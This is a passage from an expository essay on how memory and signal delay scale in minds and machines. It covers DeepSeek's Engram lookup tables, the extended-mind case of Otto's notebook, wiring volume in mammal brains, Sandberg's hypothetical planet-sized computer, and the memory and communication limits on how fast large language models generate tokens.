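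The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has a still simpler design called Engram (not to be confused with Jessy Lin's company). In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observed that ordinary models waste computation on recognising familiar phrases. One model needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular woman. After the first two layers, it had identified only the country of Wales.

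Engram looks up such phrases in a large table. For each token, it takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn each sequence into several row numbers. It reads those rows and combines them into one vector. Different phrases can share a row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so the model compares the vector with what it has worked out from the context. The comparison gives a number between 0 and 1, called the gate, which is close to 0 if the retrieved information doesn't fit the context. The model multiplies the information by the gate before using it.

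Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each used 3.8 billion weights per token. The table shows their scores, in percent, on a broad exam (MMLU), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and difficult reasoning problems (BBH).

| Model | Total weights | Weights in the Engram table | MMLU | TriviaQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 4.1 billion | None | 48.6 | 33.0 | 42.8 |
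| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | None | 57.4 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Experts and Engram | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 60.4 | 50.7 | 55.9 |
| Experts and a larger Engram | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 60.6 | 51.8 | 57.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the experts, which raised the trivia score by nearly 16 points with little extra computation per token. Moving some of the experts' weights into an Engram table raised reasoning scores more than trivia scores. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer need to combine words into phrases, which leaves more layers for harder processing. In their comparison, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to roughly layer 12 of the mixture-of-experts model.

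More than tripling the size of the table added only 0.2 points on the exam and 1.1 on trivia, and the score on one programming test fell. Cheng and colleagues believe the larger model needed more training. In smaller experiments, they found the table should take only 20 to 25 percent of the weights that each token leaves unused. Giving it much more made the model worse, because a table of phrases can't do the experts' reasoning.

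The table seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. These results may exaggerate the table's role, because the model had never been trained to work without it.

Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can calculate them before the model starts on a token and fetch the rows from slower memory while the first layer is still working. Bilardi and colleagues found this situation, where no address depends on an earlier result, easy to speed up. When Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's main memory instead of on the AI chip, output fell by 1.9 percent for a model with 4 billion other weights and by 2.8 percent for one with 8 billion.

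DeepSeek has since used the design in a released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's Engram tables hold 196 billion weights at one byte each. For each token, the software fetches 48 rows of 256 bytes from main memory, or about 12 kilobytes out of 196 gigabytes. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a Qwen model that also uses a version of Engram.

A still larger table could be stored farther away. If a 30-layer model takes 20 milliseconds per token, each layer takes about 0.67 milliseconds, which is long enough to read from a flash drive. If the model needs a table's rows only after 15 layers, there are about 10 milliseconds to fetch them, enough for light to make a round trip to a store 1,500 kilometres away. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) treats the time available before each layer as a deadline for fetching its rows.

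Engram is therefore a partial exception to premise 3. The model looks information up at every token, with almost no delay and without first deciding to search. This works only when the last few words identify the knowledge needed. A row for "the Milky Way" does not help when the text refers to "the galaxy we live in", and no sequence of three words would lead from the bridge to the brittle alloy. Adding a fact to the table also requires training, whereas a retrieval system can store a new document in seconds.

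### Otto's notebook

If a look-up can be this quick and automatic, it is harder to say where a mind ends and its records begin. The same difficulty arises with Otto, who writes everything down because he has Alzheimer's disease. In Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, which continues his story, Otto fills his notebook and finds it hard to search, so his nephew gives him a laptop with plenty of space and a search program. Otto can now easily extend his memory, but he relies on the program to find anything in it.

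A common objection is that Otto only reads the museum's address, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers replied that this begs the question by assuming that the notebook is outside Otto's mind. They pointed to the robot in the film *The Terminator*, whose memories appear as text in its field of view. This is an unusual way to recall something, but they saw no reason to deny that the robot remembers it. Retrieved passages also reach a language model as text, so if the reply works for Otto, it should work for a model too.

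Whether a particular store counts as part of a mind then depends on their four conditions. One is that its owner rarely acts without consulting it, as is true of Otto and his notebook. Software that searches a store before every reply meets this condition, but a model that has to initiate each search itself may not. The information must also be directly and easily available. Half a second is probably quick enough, but a passage that the search ranks below 2,000 others is hardly available, even though the store contains it.

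Otto also trusts what he finds without question. A model that treated web pages this way would accept anything anyone posted, so it should not meet this condition for the web, though it might for notes it had written itself. Those notes would also meet the remaining condition, that the owner endorsed the information in the past, though Clark and Chalmers doubted that belief always requires this. An AI's mind could therefore include its own notes, if its software searched them automatically and reliably, but not a library of two billion passages by strangers.

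Even in a notebook that meets all four conditions, correcting one entry does not update the others, and this matters as the notebook grows. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will probably change any other plans that depended on the old address. Otto can write down the new address, but the old one stays wherever he wrote it until he finds and corrects each entry. A retrieval system has the same weakness, because adding a correction does not remove the outdated passages, and a later search may return either.

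## The space that connections take, in brains and in large machines

Unlike the pages of Otto's notebook, the memories in Inga's brain are connected by axons and synapses, which let one memory affect the rest. According to premise 4, the volume of such connections grows faster than the number of elements they join.

Mammals provide a natural test, because some have about a thousand times as many neurons as others and all of them have to fit their wiring inside a skull. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is grey matter, which contains neurons, synapses and the short fibres between neighbouring neurons. The white matter below it is mostly long axons, many of them coated in myelin, a fatty substance that speeds up their signals.

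### If every neuron could reach every other

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, considered a group of *n* neurons in which every neuron's branches pass close enough to every other neuron to form a synapse. They call each of these meeting points a potential synapse. Real synapses form at only 10 to 30 percent of them. The delay between two neurons is the length of the path between them divided by the speed of the signal.

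Signals travel faster in thicker fibres, but thicker fibres take up more room. In fibres without myelin, speed grows only as the square root of the diameter. Once such fibres fill most of the tissue, making them four times thicker makes the whole network four times wider. Signals then travel twice as fast over four times the distance, so they take twice as long. Making fibres very thin also lengthens the delay, because signals keep getting slower while the network can't get much smaller, since synapses don't shrink along with the fibres. According to Wen and Chklovskii's equations, the delay is shortest when fibres fill about two thirds of the volume. Synapses take up most of the rest.

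Each of the *n* neurons has about *n* potential synapses, so the network has about *n*² of them, and its volume grows as *n*². Its width grows as the cube root of its volume. The best fibre diameter does not depend on *n*, so the speed stays the same and the delay grows in step with the width:

*t* ∝ *n*^(2/3).

Wen and Chklovskii assumed that local circuits cannot tolerate delays much longer than a millisecond, about the duration of a neural pulse. With synapses of realistic size, this limits a local circuit to about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a small block of grey matter whose neurons are densely connected. The agreement is loose, since a limit of three milliseconds would allow five times as many neurons.

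The delays for whole brains are so long that the exact limit hardly matters. A mouse's cortex has about 10 million neurons, and wiring them all this way would cause a delay of about 50 milliseconds. For the human cortex, with about 10 billion neurons, it would be several seconds.

### One long axon per neuron

Brains avoid such delays by connecting neurons densely only to their neighbours. Most cortical neurons also send one long axon to another part of the brain. In large brains most of these axons have myelin, which makes signal speed proportional to the axon's diameter rather than to its square root.

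The size of a brain wired this way depends on how much room its long axons need. *N* axons of length *L* and diameter *D* have a volume of about *NLD*². If they fill the brain, and each one runs across a good part of it, the brain's volume is also about *L*³. Setting the two equal gives

*L* = √*N* × *D*.

Signals travel at a speed of *BD*, where *B* is about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). The delay is therefore

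*T* = *L* / (*BD*) = √*N* / *B*.

The diameter has cancelled out. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they also make the brain wider by the same factor.

The formula gives a delay of about 20 milliseconds for 10 billion neurons and about 0.6 milliseconds for the mouse's 10 million. Wen and Chklovskii ignored numerical factors close to one, so they claim only that these figures have the right order of magnitude. As a simple check, the formula for *L* predicts that ten billion axons one micrometre thick would make a brain about 10 centimetres across, close to the size of a human brain.

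A real brain also contains grey matter. Wen and Chklovskii's equations then imply that the white matter's share of the brain is the square of the ratio of the minimum delay to the actual delay. In a human brain, the minimum average delay is 20 milliseconds, however thick the axons are. If white matter fills 40 percent of the brain, the average delay should be about 1.6 times the minimum, or 32 milliseconds. Reducing it to 22 milliseconds would take axons so thick that white matter filled 83 percent of the brain, and the whole brain would have about three and a half times its present volume.

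The same reasoning explains why brains keep grey and white matter apart. Long axons running through the grey matter would push neighbouring neurons apart. Thicker local fibres could not make up for the added distance, because their speed grows only as the square root of their diameter. Bundling the long axons together keeps the local circuits compact. From the sizes of fibres and the number of local connections, Wen and Chklovskii calculated that the cortex should be about a millimetre thick, which fits the anatomy well. Their theory fits the mouse less well, because it favours a different layout for such a small brain than the smooth sheet of the mouse's cortex.

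### What happens as brains grow

If every neuron kept its one long axon and the same number of local connections, white matter would take up a growing share of the brain as *N* increased. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier estimates consistent with this, in which white matter makes up 11 percent of the brain in mice, 27 percent in macaques and 40 to 41 percent in chimpanzees and humans.

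But animals with the same number of neurons can have very different amounts of white matter. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, compared five rodents, from the mouse to the capybara, with primates from marmosets to baboons. One half of a capybara's cortex has about 150 million neurons and 5 cubic centimetres of white matter. One half of an owl monkey's cortex has about 200 million neurons but only 1.3 cubic centimetres of white matter.

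The gap widens with size. The table shows how much each quantity changes when the cortex has ten times as many neurons, according to curves fitted by Ventura-Antunes and colleagues.

| Quantity | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of white matter | 100 times larger | 12 times larger |
| Average cross-section of a long axon | About twice as large | About the same |
| Share of neurons with an axon in the white matter | About the same | About 30 percent smaller |
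| Average time for a signal to travel through the white matter | 3.5 times longer | 1.6 times longer |

Only the first row comes from direct measurements of volume. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues inferred the other three from the volume and surface area of the white matter and the number of supporting cells in it, so the travel times are estimates from a model of the cortex.

Rodent brains closely fit Wen and Chklovskii's square-root law. If the width of the brain grows as √*N* × *D*, its wiring volume grows as *N*^(3/2) × *D*³. In rodents, the average axon's cross-section grows as about *N*^0.32, so its diameter, *D*, grows as *N*^0.16. The formula then gives a volume that grows as *N*^1.98, and the measured exponent was 2.01. The estimated delay grows as *N*^0.54, compared with *N*^0.5 under the square-root law. Five species is a small sample, but neither team fitted its figures to the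 other's.

Primates are a problem for premise 4 because their white matter may have grown no faster than their number of neurons, *N*. It grew as *N*^1.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent from 0.84 to 1.32. Larger primate brains save space by sending a smaller share of their neurons' axons through the white matter and by folding the cortex, which shortens the average path. The premise therefore needs the condition that each element keeps as many long connections as before. If elements keep fewer, the volume of wiring need not outgrow their number.

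Ardesch and colleagues looked for this loss of connections in brain scans of 14 primate species. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and used the movement of water along nerve fibres to trace which regions were linked. In the Senegal galago, a small primate with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres, 52 percent of the possible links existed. In the great apes, including humans, 31 to 37 percent did. Links also became more local, with those shorter than a fifth of the brain's length making up 36 percent of the total in the galago and 60 percent in humans.

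This kind of tracing misses some fibres and finds others that don't exist. Half of the species had only one animal in the study, and Ardesch and colleagues scanned the smaller monkeys' brains after death but scanned living people. They also cite a 2020 study by Assaf and colleagues that found overall connectivity stayed about the same across mammals, because stronger connections within each half of the brain made up for weaker ones between the halves.

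The corpus callosum, the thick band of axons that joins the two halves of the brain, gives better evidence because its size is visible on an ordinary scan. Galagos have one square centimetre of it for every 90 square centimetres of cortex, chimpanzees one for every 132, and humans one for every 211.

### Whether thicker axons make up for the distance

A brain could instead keep its long connections and make them faster, and some evidence suggests that larger brains do. Every known rhythm of electrical activity in the human brain also occurs, in the same frequency band, in every other mammal examined (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014, *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*). Mammalian brains differ several thousandfold in volume, so if delays grew with distance, we might expect at least the rhythms that involve distant regions to be slower in larger brains. The time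 between a sight or sound and the brain's electrical response is also only modestly longer in humans than in rodents.

But most long axons in the human brain are thin. Liewald and colleagues measured them under an electron microscope in three human brains and one macaque brain. The human axons ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres in diameter, with averages below one micrometre in nearly every sample. In the corpus callosum, the average was between 0.64 and 0.74 micrometres in humans and 0.69 in the macaque, although a human brain is more than ten times larger than a macaque's. The human tissue came from elderly donors and was in poor condition, and each sample covered about a thousandth of a square millimetre. Even so, the averages would have to be badly wrong for axon diameter to have increased in proportion to brain width.

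At Wen and Chklovskii's rate of 5 metres per second per micrometre, a signal takes about 29 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres in a 0.7-micrometre axon and about 2 milliseconds in a 9-micrometre axon. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if a few thick axons carry the urgent signals and the thin majority carry the rest. Liewald and colleagues report that earlier comparisons between species found this pattern in the corpus callosum, where most axons had similar diameters in small and large brains and only a few were much thicker in the large ones. They also warn that electrical recordings tend to pick up fast axons, so physiologists may underestimate the number of slow ones.

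Thick axons have to be rare because they take up so much room. Suppose that a brain consists entirely of long axons and that one in every hundred becomes ten times thicker. The thick axons will then need as much space as all the others together, which makes the brain about 1.4 times as wide. Signals in the thick axons will cross it in a seventh of the time they took before, but signals in the other 99 percent will take 40 percent longer.

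Slow connections may also change how a large brain divides its work. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1994 simulation in which Ringo and colleagues trained a neural network, modelled on macaque anatomy, to tell patterns apart. One version represented a small brain and another a large brain, in which signals took longer to pass between the two halves. When they cut the connections between the halves after training, the small brain's performance fell faster and further. The halves of the large brain had learned to work more independently.

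Hänggi and colleagues found a similar tendency in people. They traced fibres in scans of 138 adults and compared people with larger and smaller brains. The larger brains had stronger connections within each half but only marginally stronger ones between the halves, and the difference did not depend on sex. The scans can't show that delay is the cause, since a shortage of space would have the same effect.

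Liewald and colleagues suggest that slow axons may be useful, because a wide range of delays could have made new mental abilities possible. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that all delay is harmful.

### Sandberg's ball of wire

Unlike evolution, the designers of a machine can use the thinnest workable links without slowing the signals, because the speed of light in a glass fibre hardly depends on its thickness. The links still need room, as Sandberg found when he sketched a planet-sized computer he called Zeus.

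Zeus is a ball of nearly solid diamond-like material, 9,000 kilometres in radius. Its basic units, or nodes, process and store information. Each node is 0.3 millimetres across, so light crosses it in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), which is also how long the node takes to switch. A single node therefore has a delay ratio of 1. Each node is linked to 100 others, 99 of them close by and one in a distant part of the ball. Since two nodes share each long link, there is half a long link per node.

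Sandberg considered three layouts: nodes packed in a core with the links around them, nodes in clusters throughout the ball, and nodes in a layer at the surface with the links running through the interior. The surface layer wastes the least space and is the easiest to cool. The human cortex is arranged this way, with white matter inside and grey matter outside.

He assumed that a link has a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, the area of a square 100 nanometres on a side. The average distance between two points on the surface of a ball is 1.33 times its radius, or about 12,000 kilometres for Zeus. The volume of long links per node is therefore

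½ × 1.2 × 10⁷ × 10⁻¹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres.

A node takes up 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres, so the links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. Together, the nodes form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick on a ball of wire.

Sandberg's count of 5 × 10³⁷ nodes does not follow from these volumes. That many nodes would take up about as much space as the Sun, even without links. Dividing the volume of the ball, 3.05 × 10²¹ cubic metres, by the combined volume of one node and its share of the links gives about 5 × 10²⁸. The thickness he gives for the layer matches this lower number, so the error affects only the count and the figures he derived from it.

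At Drexler's molecular density, Zeus's nodes could store about 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits if they were used only for memory. A solid ball of memory the same size as Zeus could store about 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ bits, or 2,200 times as much. A single long link takes up about an eighth of a cubic centimetre, which could instead hold 6 × 10²⁰ bits.

The links also make Zeus slower. Light takes 60 milliseconds to cross Zeus, but without the links the same nodes would fit in a ball 690 kilometres in radius, which light could cross in about 5 milliseconds. With a hundredth as many long links, a ball the size of Zeus would have room for about 95 times as many nodes.

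These results depend heavily on the thickness of the links. Because the links get longer as the ball grows, the ratio of link volume to node volume is proportional to the radius. With Sandberg's thin links, the two volumes are equal at a radius of about 4 kilometres, so wiring would take up little of the space in any machine much smaller than that. But an ordinary glass fibre is 125 micrometres across and takes up more than a million times as much room per unit length. With fibres of that size, the volumes are equal at a radius of about 3 millimetres. Copper wiring already determined the size of Zinoviev's ten-metre computer.

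Sandberg mentions beams of light in empty space as an alternative to fibres. These beams can pass through each other, but they spread as they travel. To keep a beam of infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre narrow over 12,000 kilometres, the transmitter and receiver would each have to be a few metres wide, about ten thousand times the width of a node.

### How fast the delay grows

Delay in Zeus follows the same scaling law as in Wen and Chklovskii's model of the brain. Each of Zeus's *N* nodes needs a fixed number of long links, whose length is proportional to the machine's radius. Once these links fill the ball, the number of nodes can grow only as the square of the radius, so the delay grows as √*N*.

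The design that uses the most wire gives every pair of nodes a separate one, so *N* nodes need about *N*²/2 wires. If each wire has cross-section *a* and is as long as the machine is wide, *L*, the wires fill a volume of *N*²*La*/2. Setting this equal to the machine's volume, *L*³, gives *L* = *N*√(*a*/2), so the machine's width is proportional to the number of nodes. Wen and Chklovskii's densely connected network takes less space because each neuron has one branching axon that serves all its synapses, instead of a separate fibre for each.

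The table compares these designs. All the figures are estimates, made by assuming that wire thickness and signal speed stay fixed and that wiring fills most of the volume in every design except passive storage.

| Design | Delay grows as | Volume with 1,000 times as many elements | Delay with 1,000 times as many elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive storage, with no wiring between elements | *N*^(1/3) | 1,000 times larger | 10 times longer |
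| A fixed number of long links per element | *N*^(1/2) | 32,000 times larger | 32 times longer |
| Every element within reach of every other, through shared branching wires | *N*^(2/3) | A million times larger | 100 times longer |
| A separate wire for every pair | *N* | A billion times larger | 1,000 times longer |

The estimate for primates, *N*^0.19, is lower than any of these. It describes the average connection, and in larger primate brains a greater share of connections are local. This does not shorten the distance for a signal that has to go from one end of the brain to the other.

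The table counts elements, but a brain stores much of what it learns in the connections between them. In Wen and Chklovskii's densely connected network, a thousand times as many neurons have a million times as many potential synapses. The delay grows 100-fold, which is the cube root of a million, so relative to the memory gained, it grows no faster than in an archive. Premise 4 is therefore true of the network's neurons but not of the synapses that hold its memories. Built-in memory still has a disadvantage, because signals may have to cross it at every step of a thought, whereas a thinker consults an archive only to look something up.

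A mind can also get most of the benefit of full wiring from far fewer links. Telephone companies connected each house to a local exchange and the exchanges to one another, rather than running a private line between every two houses. Brains do something similar, with many links between neighbours and a few to distant regions. Network scientists call this a small-world network. An element's neighbours are usually linked to each other, yet a signal can get from any element to any other in a few steps.

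Wen and Chklovskii describe a scheme by the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg that shows how little long wiring is necessary. It divides a cortex of *N* neurons into √*N* compartments of √*N* neurons each. Within a compartment, almost every neuron can reach every other. Each neuron also sends one long axon to a different compartment, which is just enough to link every compartment to every other. A cortex of 10 billion neurons would have 100,000 compartments of 100,000 neurons each. A signal could get from any neuron to any other by going to the neighbour with the right long axon, along that axon, and then to its target. By Wen and Chklovskii's formulas, the long step would take about 20 milliseconds and the local ones about 2 each. If every neuron had to be able to reach every other directly, the same journey would take several seconds.

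Half a long link per node is also exactly enough to join Zeus's nodes in this way, because its links carry signals in both directions. Each compartment would contain about 2 × 10¹⁴ nodes and have a radius of 11 metres. A signal would take about 40 milliseconds to cross a long link, and less than a microsecond to reach the link and travel from its far end to the target. Linking every two nodes directly would save almost none of this delay, and the machine would have to be so much larger to fit the links that the delay would increase enormously.

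Sparse wiring limits how much information distant parts can exchange at once. In the Braitenberg version of Zeus, all the nodes in one compartment would share a single direct link to all the nodes in another. Sandberg considers a modest rate of a million bits a second for each link. A short question could cross the ball and its answer come back in about a tenth of a second, but copying the full memory of one node, about 10¹⁷ bits, over the same link would take more than 4,000 years.

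## Delays in the hardware that runs AI models

A language model cannot start on a token until it has chosen the one before, so each token is a serial step. According to premise 5, a larger integrated mind takes its serial steps more slowly. If that is true of present hardware, a larger model should write fewer tokens per second, even with an unlimited number of chips. Measurements and calculations mostly agree with this, but the longer distance signals must travel, which is the reason the premise gives, explains only a little of the slowdown.

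### Reading the weights for every token

To compute a token, a model multiplies lists of numbers by its weights, layer after layer. A chip can keep only a small part of a large model next to its arithmetic circuits, so it must read the rest from memory again for every token. In 16-bit form, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so eight of them, each reading an eighth of the weights, take about 5.2 milliseconds per token. At full speed, they could do the arithmetic in about a three-hundredth of that time.

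Providers use the spare arithmetic capacity to serve many people at once. A chip can read a weight once and apply it to the next token of several hundred conversations. This lowers the cost of each token but doesn't speed up any single conversation. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) calculated that a system serving only a few users leaves at least 99 percent of its main arithmetic capacity idle. In one of their examples, slowing each user's output from Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second let the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same energy. A machine mind could likewise follow hundreds of trains of thought using little more computing resources than one would need, but the extra trains would not speed up the first.

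A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, because it has them from the start. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that arithmetic often limits this first stage, while memory limits the writing that follows. They also report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

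Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is made of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor. Ma and Patterson report that a stack in 2013 held up to 4 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes) and delivered 128 gigabytes a second, while the 2026 generation holds up to 64 gibibytes and delivers 2,048 gigabytes a second. Both figures have grown 16-fold, so reading a full stack still takes about 34 milliseconds.

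A model that filled such memory and used every weight for each token could therefore write at most about 30 tokens a second. Bandwidth alone would not make a larger model slower if the number of chips grew in proportion to its size, since each chip would still read only its own share of the weights. Making the model faster would require spreading it over more chips than are needed to hold it.

### Why adding chips stops helping

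When several chips share a layer of a model, each multiplies its part of the weights by its part of the input, which gives it only a partial sum for each result. The next layer cannot begin until all the chips have finished, added their partial sums together and sent the totals to every chip that needs them. This step of adding and sharing is called an all-reduce.

Consider a model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer. If each exchange takes 5 microseconds, the exchanges for one token take

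100 × 2 × 5 microseconds = 1 millisecond.

The table is for a model with 140 gigabytes of weights running on H100s. The model cannot generate more than 1,000 tokens a second, however fast the chips read the weights.

| Number of chips | Time to read the weights | Time for exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1 ms | 160 |
| 64 | 0.65 ms | 1 ms | 600 |
| 512 | 0.08 ms | 1 ms | 920 |
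| Unlimited | 0 | 1 ms | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law applies here too, because the exchanges are the part of the job that cannot run in parallel. Going from 8 chips to 64 nearly quadruples the speed, but going from 64 to 512 raises it by only about half.

Developers can also divide a model by layer, so that one group of chips handles the first few layers and passes its result to the next group. This requires few exchanges between groups and makes room for a larger model. But it doesn't make the model faster, because the groups work on each token in turn and their reading times add up.

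The table is too kind to large machines, because an exchange usually takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the effect. Erdil wrote the paper at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In his simplest model, *N* chips divide each table of weights along both its rows and its columns, so each exchange involves about √*N* of them. The chips pass messages around a ring at one microsecond per hop, and each result takes two trips around. With four exchanges per layer, the time per token is

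layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + bytes of weights / (*N* × bandwidth).

The first term grows with *N* and the second shrinks, so speed peaks at a certain number of chips. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, that number is 26, which gives 234 tokens a second. The same formula gives about 160 tokens a second for 100 chips and about 50 for 1,000.

In practice, engineers would connect 1,000 chips in a tree rather than in rings. Messages merge as they travel up the tree and spread out again on the way down, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of chips. Erdil's fuller model uses a tree and includes some fixed delays from Nvidia's standard software, about 6.8 microseconds to start an exchange and 4 to start a calculation. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, so these fixed delays alone add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to fewer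 than 300 tokens a second.

### Do larger models write more slowly?

In Erdil's simple formula, the time per token grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights when each model runs on its best number of chips. Part of the increase comes from reading more weights, and part comes from the extra layers that developers usually give larger models. Each extra layer adds serial steps, however well the work within it runs in parallel.

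Google researchers published measurements in 2022 that roughly fit the square-root rule. Their fastest times per token were 4 milliseconds for a model with 8 billion weights, 13 for one with 62 billion and 32 for one with 540 billion. Starting from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the larger two. It also fitted commercial services in 2024, when the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second and Llama 3 70B at about 150.

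These are the most direct tests of premise 5 on real machines, and they support it. A model with 68 times as many weights took eight times as long per step, even though its developers were trying to make it fast. The exponent matches the square-root law for long wiring in brains, but the cause is different, since Erdil's formula does not depend on the distance between chips.

Mixture-of-experts models are an exception to the rule that larger models run slower, because they read only some of their weights for each token. Erdil estimated a maximum of 215 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer weights but uses all of them. A model slows down as it uses more of its memory in each step, and designers can limit that amount while the total grows.

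Speculative decoding is another way round the serial step. A small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then replaces that one. Erdil calculated that this would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost per token, assuming that the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80 percent. At that rate, a pass cannot yield more than five tokens on average, however long the draft. The method saves time on tokens that a smaller model can predict, so it would help least with the steps that need the larger model.

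### How fast could the hardware become?

Davies and colleagues made more optimistic assumptions about the hardware than Erdil. They assumed three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds when fewer than 16 chips share the work and 1.5 microseconds when more do. They ignored delays from software. The table shows the maximum number of tokens per second one user could receive, with a context of 4,000 tokens and chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

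| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

At 128 chips, reading the weights of the 405-billion-weight model takes about 0.72 milliseconds and the exchanges take about 0.57. Infinitely fast memory would therefore raise the model's speed only to about 1,760 tokens a second. The DeepSeek figures are probably too low for a single user, because the formula assumes that the chips read the whole model for every token instead of just the experts that token needs.

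For Llama 3 70B, the highest speed in the table is nine times Erdil's 234. Part of the gap arises because Davies and colleagues stored each weight in one byte instead of two, but most of it comes from different estimates of how long an exchange takes. Erdil described what buyers of H100s could do with standard software, and services in 2024 came close to his figures, while Davies and colleagues described what very careful engineering might achieve. They agree that once memory is fast enough, the exchanges determine the speed.

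On-chip SRAM is much faster than HBM, but a chip has room for far less of it. Davies and colleagues considered a design with 512 megabytes of SRAM per chip. The chip can read all of it in about 4 microseconds, over 5,000 times faster than their HBM chip can read its 96 gigabytes. Holding a 405-gigabyte model would take nearly 800 of the SRAM chips but only five of the HBM chips. Another design joins 25 chips' worth of circuits on one large piece of silicon. It holds 11 gigabytes and cuts the time for an exchange to 0.8 microseconds, but the model would still need 37 of them.

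Davies and colleagues expected designs like these, along with denser stacked DRAM, to reach between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second with a long context. They thought that reaching 10,000 would take a smaller model, a shorter context or a way of producing several tokens at once. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and Cerebras both designed chips that relied on SRAM alone about a decade ago, but language models outgrew the chips and both companies later had to add external DRAM. A designer could go further and build the weights into the circuits themselves, so that the chip would not have to read them from memory. Learning anything new would then mean making a new chip, at least for the weights that had to change.

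Ma and Patterson recommend research on high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack could hold about 512 gigabytes, roughly ten times as much as a comparable HBM stack, with the same bandwidth. Each read would take microseconds to begin, and frequent writing would wear the flash out, so it would suit weights better than a key-value cache. Reading a full stack would take about 310 milliseconds, roughly ten times as long as reading a full HBM stack, so the extra capacity would most help a model that needs only a small part of its weights at a time.

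Fewer chips could then hold such a model, so they would need to exchange less data. *FLINT* (2026), a proposal for a flash-based system, breaks down the delays caused by spreading a model over more chips just to make it fit. The largest part of the delay comes from uneven work. If many tokens need an expert on one chip, the other chips finish early and have to wait for it.

### The distance between chips

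A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, or 50 nanoseconds for 10 metres. Chips that share a layer usually sit within a few metres of each other. Even at 10 metres, the signal's travel time would be only about 3 percent of the 1.5 microseconds that Davies and colleagues allowed for an exchange, and a smaller share of the times in Erdil's model. The rest comes from switches, software and waiting for the slowest chip.

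Engineers can therefore still shorten the delay a good deal. Ma and Patterson suggest networks with more direct links, so that messages pass through fewer switches, and switches that add up the partial sums themselves. They also suggest that when a message is late, a chip could continue with an earlier result or a made-up one, provided the model's answers remain good enough. *SiFAR* (2026) proposes an all-reduce that needs no synchronisation.

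None of these methods can send signals faster than light, so distance would cause most of the delay in a large enough machine. In the worked example, each exchange took 5 microseconds. Even with perfect electronics, a signal would take that long to cross a machine one kilometre wide, so the same limit of 1,000 tokens a second would apply. If the machine were 4,800 kilometres wide, each crossing would take 24 milliseconds, and a token with 200 exchanges would take 4.8 seconds. The reason given in Premise 5 is correct for a machine that size. In a single data centre, the number of parts that have to coordinate matters more than the distance between them.

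### Small memories beside each processor

Some computer architects want to give large numbers of processors a single shared memory of up to a petabyte, so that a program can grow without the programmer deciding where the data goes. Dayo and colleagues argue against this in *The Future of Memory*, because moving data over longer connections takes too much energy and bandwidth.

A comparison of four ways to attach memory shows how quickly energy use rises as the connections get farther apart. Tighter construction fits more connections, so each can run more slowly and use less energy. The last column applies the comparison's energy figures to the 140 gigabytes of weights that Llama 3 70B reads for one token.

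| Where the memory is | Spacing of the connections | Bandwidth per chip | Energy to read 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the processor chip | 0.028 micrometres | 131 terabytes a second | 0.006 joules |
| Bonded directly onto it | 9 micrometres | 2.5 terabytes a second | 0.7 joules |
| In the same package (HBM) | 36 micrometres | 1.2 terabytes a second | 2.2 joules |
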